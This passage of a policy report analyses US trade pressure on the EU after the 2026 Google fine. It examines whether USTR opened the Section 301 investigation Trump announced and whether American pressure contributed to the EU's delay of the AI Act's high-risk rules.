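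Greer complained mainly about timing. Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was trying to resolve concerns about the DMA through "responsible, constructive dialogue" and that the EU's actions undermined this. MLex's *EU action against Google threatens transatlantic stability, US trade rep says* (2026) reports him saying that real dialogue could happen only "during a ceasefire".

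A ceasefire would presumably mean no new penalties during the talks. The Commission could agree to that without changing any law, so Šefčovič's condition did not rule it out. But it was incompatible with Ribera's view of her job. She spoke of a "duty to defend rule of law", and a regulator that suspends cases against American companies because their government asked for talks can no longer say it treats all companies alike.

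On 24 July, a day after Greer had talked about saving the negotiations, Trump announced an immediate trade investigation in a social media post. He said it would cover the "robbing" of American companies, naming Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. He predicted a substantial tariff on the EU "at the earliest possible moment" and wrote that the penalties "will be entirely reversed", which no Section 301 case can achieve by itself. Because he predicted the tariff before any investigation had taken place, an importer challenging a later tariff in court could cite the post as a sign that the result was settled in advance.

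### Whether the investigation opened

Some of those who welcomed the post treated the case as already under way. Rodrigo Balbontin, who works on trade policy at ITIF, said in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* that the administration "is initiating" an investigation. The market research firm TrendForce was more careful in *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026), noting that USTR would generally still have to publish a notice, define the scope and ask for comments. It added that by 27 July the public information consisted mainly of Trump's announcement and American criticism of the EU.

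The available lists of cases suggest that USTR had not taken those steps by the autumn. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*, as it stood in May, contained no case on EU digital rules, so whatever Greer had "in draft" in April had not yet become one. The page includes petitions and a withdrawn case, so USTR is unlikely to have left out a full investigation of the EU. The Congressional Research Service's list of 2 November, more than three months after Trump's post, did not include one either. In the Brazilian case, by contrast, Greer opened the investigation six days after Trump announced it in a letter to Brazil's president.

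So by early November, USTR had most likely not opened the investigation announced in July 2026. The 12-month deadline for a decision starts only when a case opens, and until then the EU has no formal request for consultations to answer and companies have no hearing at which to object. Staffing may partly explain the delay, given what Greer told Congress in April and the size of the cases his office was already running. He may also have preferred to keep the investigation as a threat, since he had said he wanted outcomes more than tariffs.

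### After the announcement

Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, told Euronews after the fine that he feared further escalation and expected more action from the United States. The Commission avoided escalating the dispute. By early August, it had extended the suspension of its countermeasures against American goods, according to EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026).

The US government's next public threat, on 14 August, concerned the EU's directives on corporate sustainability, which require large companies to report on environmental and human rights matters and to address harm in their supply chains. Washington acknowledged "some positive reforms" but promised "any actions necessary to address unreasonable burdens on U.S. commerce", according to *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026). The wording is close to that of Section 301. The United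 States had a stronger case here than on the DMA, because the EU had made specific promises about these directives in the joint statement. The same is true of the EU's carbon border levy, whose effect on American trade USTR has examined, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*.

The tariff that USTR proposed on 25 November, with a ceiling of 15 percent for the EU, comes from a separate investigation of excess manufacturing capacity. It is not the tariff Trump had promised in July. USTR (2026) opened the capacity investigation on 11 March, more than four months before the Google fine. The November determination concerns factory output and makes no finding on the DMA.

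The 15 percent rate also makes a link with the fine less likely. The United States had already accepted that ceiling for most EU goods in the joint statement, so the proposal would largely recreate the existing tariff on a new legal basis after the Supreme Court's ruling. To punish the EU under Section 301 for its treatment of Google, Greer would still have to open a case about that treatment.

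## Whether US trade pressure helped delay the AI Act

The EU has refused to change the DMA or the DSA at Greer's request, but in July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by at least a year. American pressure could more plausibly have influenced the AI Act than the other two laws, although Greer has talked about it the least.

### What Greer and USTR have said about AI rules

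USTR's clearest objection to the AI Act is in the National Trade Estimate, its yearly list of what it considers significant foreign trade barriers. *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, compares the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 report, published under Katherine Tai, left out the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The 2025 report added both the DMA and the AI Act, which NetChoice describes as "a new compliance burden".

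St. Louis (2026) reports in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that the AI Act appears again in the 2026 edition. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the listing, so an admirer and a critic of USTR agree that the agency treats the law as a barrier.

IAPP's *A view from DC* (2025) notes that Greer had just completed his first month in office when the 2025 report came out. He probably had little part in preparing it, but he had been in charge for a full year by the next one. That edition also objects to AI policies in five other jurisdictions, including Japan's subsidies for domestic AI capacity and procurement rules in South Korea and Ecuador. Those complaints are about governments favouring their own industries, a more traditional trade grievance than the cost of complying with a safety law.

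A listing in USTR's report does not open an investigation or authorise a tariff. USTR prepares the report partly from public comments, and industry had asked it to include AI rules. The Consumer Technology Association included AI measures among the barriers it raised with Greer in October 2025. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, told USTR that the DMA, the EU's data protection law and the AI Act each cost major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance costs. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so any such spending on the Act must be for preparation or for duties that already apply.

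Greer's statements mostly name laws other than the AI Act. When USTR (2026) released the 2026 report, he promised to address "the unfair trade practices detailed in this report" but did not mention AI. De La Feld reports that in Brussels in November 2025 he spoke of the DMA "and similar regulations". He referred to the DMA "and other laws" at the Hudson Institute in April 2026, and to the DMA "and other actions" in USTR's statement on the Google fine that July. These phrases could include the AI Act, but the accompanying complaints about size thresholds and repeated fines don't fit it well, because the Act has no revenue threshold and its main duties had not started.

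Greer came closest to discussing an EU AI law at the House hearing of 16 April 2026. Representative Cline listed EU measures there, including the Cloud and AI Development Act, an initiative on computing capacity that is separate from the AI Act. In his reply, Greer called the listed measures "all of these unfair and discriminatory laws and practices", according to *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*. He did not say what was wrong with the Cloud and AI Development Act.

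Some EU action on AI does not involve the AI Act, so changing the Act's timetable does not affect it. In December 2025 the Commission opened antitrust investigations into how Alphabet and Meta use their own AI in their platforms, as Semafor reported alongside Greer's complaint about EU enforcement. The DMA can also affect AI products. Apple has not released its Siri AI in the EU, but Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that was Apple's own decision and that "nothing" in the DMA prevented a launch, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Greer's campaign against the DMA therefore matters for AI companies even when he does not mention AI.

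### How the timetable changed

The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, part of a wider package to simplify EU digital laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the conditional start and kept the fixed dates.

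The two institutions agreed only shortly before the old deadline. Talks broke off on 29 April 2026 after 12 hours because they disagreed about how the AI Act should overlap with sector-specific laws, according to Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

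| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The law also made lasting changes. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but they must still take measures to support it. Some relief for small firms now also covers somewhat larger ones. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The law did not change the timetable for developers of general-purpose models, whose duties had begun in August 2025.

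One change made the AI Act stricter by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably produce such material, unless the provider has put reasonable safeguards in place.

### Evidence of American influence

The most direct evidence comes from an unnamed senior EU official. Twelve days before the proposal, the *Financial Times* quoted the official as saying that Brussels was "engaging" with Washington about changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. The article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), adds that EU officials were wary of provoking White House retaliation. It says that Brussels had accepted that summer's trade deal partly because it feared a trade war or a cut in American weapons and intelligence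 for Ukraine.

Other outlets repeated the claim but added little. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) credits the *Financial Times* and says Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Nolan's *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (2025) also relies on the *Financial Times*, but Nolan obtained a reply from the Commission. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was considering a delay to "targeted parts" of the law and had made no formal decision. The reply as quoted does not address the talks with Washington.

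"Engaging" could mean that American officials asked for particular changes, or that the Commission briefed them on changes it had already planned.

Washington and American companies clearly wanted weaker rules. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry. Meta and Alphabet had pressed for changes for months, according to the *Financial Times* report, while the administration warned against measures that could provoke trade tensions. The US Chamber of Commerce sent a senior vice president, Sean Heather, to give evidence at a House hearing on the AI Act that May (Heather, 2025, *Written Testimony of Sean Heather*). This shows that they wanted weaker rules and pressed for them, but not that the pressure worked.

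The Commission published its proposal for the delay five days before Greer and Lutnick were in Brussels, where they met Virkkunen, who had presented it. The delay therefore cannot have been a concession won at that meeting. The Commission may still have wanted something to show its visitors, and De La Feld wrote that the package "already winks at US multinationals". But the Commission had been collecting evidence on how to simplify its digital laws since September.

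As early as March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped shape the AI Act warned against watering it down to please Trump, Fortune (2025) reported. They were concerned about a draft code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, not the dates for high-risk systems. Their warning shows that people close to the law thought the Commission might give way, but it is not evidence that the Commission later did.

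Critics described the deal that Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026 as Europe giving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). That criticism is about corporate lobbying, and American companies, which had European allies, could have persuaded the EU without tariffs.

### Reasons within the EU

In mid-2025 Virkkunen told Politico that the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. This is a narrow denial, because American negotiators could still raise the AI Act and the Commission could discuss it with them outside the trade talks. Her statement is therefore compatible with what the unnamed official said that November. Earlier in 2025, EU officials had also denied American influence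 after the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, according to Dataconomy's *Europe dials back AI rules*.

The late technical standards are the best-documented reason for the delay. Standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate and secure, into specifications that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Without them, each company has to guess what counts as compliance. In the law's preamble, the European Union blames the delay on missing standards and guidance and on member states that were slow to set up national authorities. It says that starting on time would have risked a significant increase in costs.

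Legislators choose which reasons to state in a preamble, so the preamble does not rule out unstated ones. But the problem of late standards was public long before the proposal. In June 2025 Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect, and she did not rule out a postponement, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that in September she opposed a delay but insisted that the standards must be ready. Two months later she presented a proposal to delay. Her change of position is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because neither the late standards nor the American pressure was new that autumn.

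Some governments also wanted more time. Bertuzzi reports that Czechia proposed a two-year delay at a ministerial meeting in June 2025 and that Germany was open to an extension, while Spain warned that simplification must not become deregulation. The EU eventually adopted a shorter delay than Czechia had proposed.

European companies other than Siemens and SAP also complained about the law. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) lists European technology groups, American cloud companies and the Trump administration as sources of pressure, and says that industries from banking to energy objected to the law's complexity. It cites a survey in which nearly 60 percent of small European technology businesses reported delays because of regulation, and fewer than a third felt confident about complying with new rules. The survey is not purely a European complaint, because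 it came from The App Association, a trade group that Apple helps to fund.

The delay also suited the Commission's general programme. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* presents the AI changes as part of a commitment to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. By May 2025, Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* was already criticising a "deregulatory shift" that risked weakening democratic oversight. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes the Commission's awkward position that summer, when it defended its digital rules as non-negotiable as a trade war loomed, but accepted that they were complicated for European businesses.

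However, competitiveness and American pressure overlap. The EU worries about falling behind the United States, where the federal government regulates AI lightly. If the Commission relaxes its rules for this reason, it is responding to American policy, even if no American official has asked it to.

### Which explanation fits best

Neither side appears to have published a record of what American officials requested. Comparing such a record with the successive drafts of the law would settle much of the question. A change would be strong evidence of American influence if it appeared only after an American request and no European government or company had wanted it.

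The content of the EU's changes is weaker evidence, but still useful. American companies are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), so a concession to Washington might have eased the duties on general-purpose models. The EU's changes did not ease them. The *Financial Times* had described a draft that gave existing generative AI systems a one-year pause, but the final law gives them four months to meet the marking rules. The new ban on intimate images also creates a risk for American developers. The special treatment of machinery and the relief for mid-sized firms address concerns within Europe. The longer delay for high-risk systems benefits both American and European companies, so American pressure could still have contributed to it.

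Greer pushed much harder on the DMA than on the AI Act, and Lutnick offered relief on steel in return for changes to the EU's digital rules, but the Commission kept the DMA and went on to fine Google. Unlike the DMA, the AI Act was missing standards, and some member states openly wanted to delay it. The EU can also postpone duties that have not started more easily than it can withdraw ones that companies already have to meet.

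Greer did not treat the delay as a victory. Three weeks after the proposal, he complained of "zero moderation" in how the EU applied the DMA and the DSA. In April 2026 he credited American pressure with stopping an increase in France's digital tax, but there is no sign that he claimed credit for the AI Act delay. The United States also made no visible concession in return for the delay, since its duties on European steel and aluminium were still 50 percent that spring.

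The EU would therefore probably have postponed the high-risk rules without American pressure. That pressure may have made the Commission more willing to propose a delay in November 2025, or to propose a longer one. Little evidence supports the stronger claim that the EU agreed to the delay as part of a trade bargain with Washington.

### The US position in late 2026

The delay has not satisfied the law's American critics. Nagrath, writing for ITIF in September 2026, argues that the cost of complying with the AI Act and the risk of fines may discourage American companies from investing in AI and so help China catch up. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules further and cooperate more closely with Washington.

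AI rules have had a lower priority in official disputes. The House Republicans who wrote to Trump in July wanted a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Washington renewed its trade pressure in August, it accused Brussels of enabling China to evade tariffs, according to *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (Euronews, 2026).

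On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This is a broader objection than Greer's, which is usually that EU rules single out American companies. The EU could in principle address Greer's objection by treating American and European developers alike, but that would not satisfy Trump, who objects to strict rules no matter who has to follow them.

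The remark has no legal effect by itself. If USTR ever opens a Section 301 case over the AI Act, the most likely cause is the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, many of them American. The EU did not delay that power, which took effect in August 2026.
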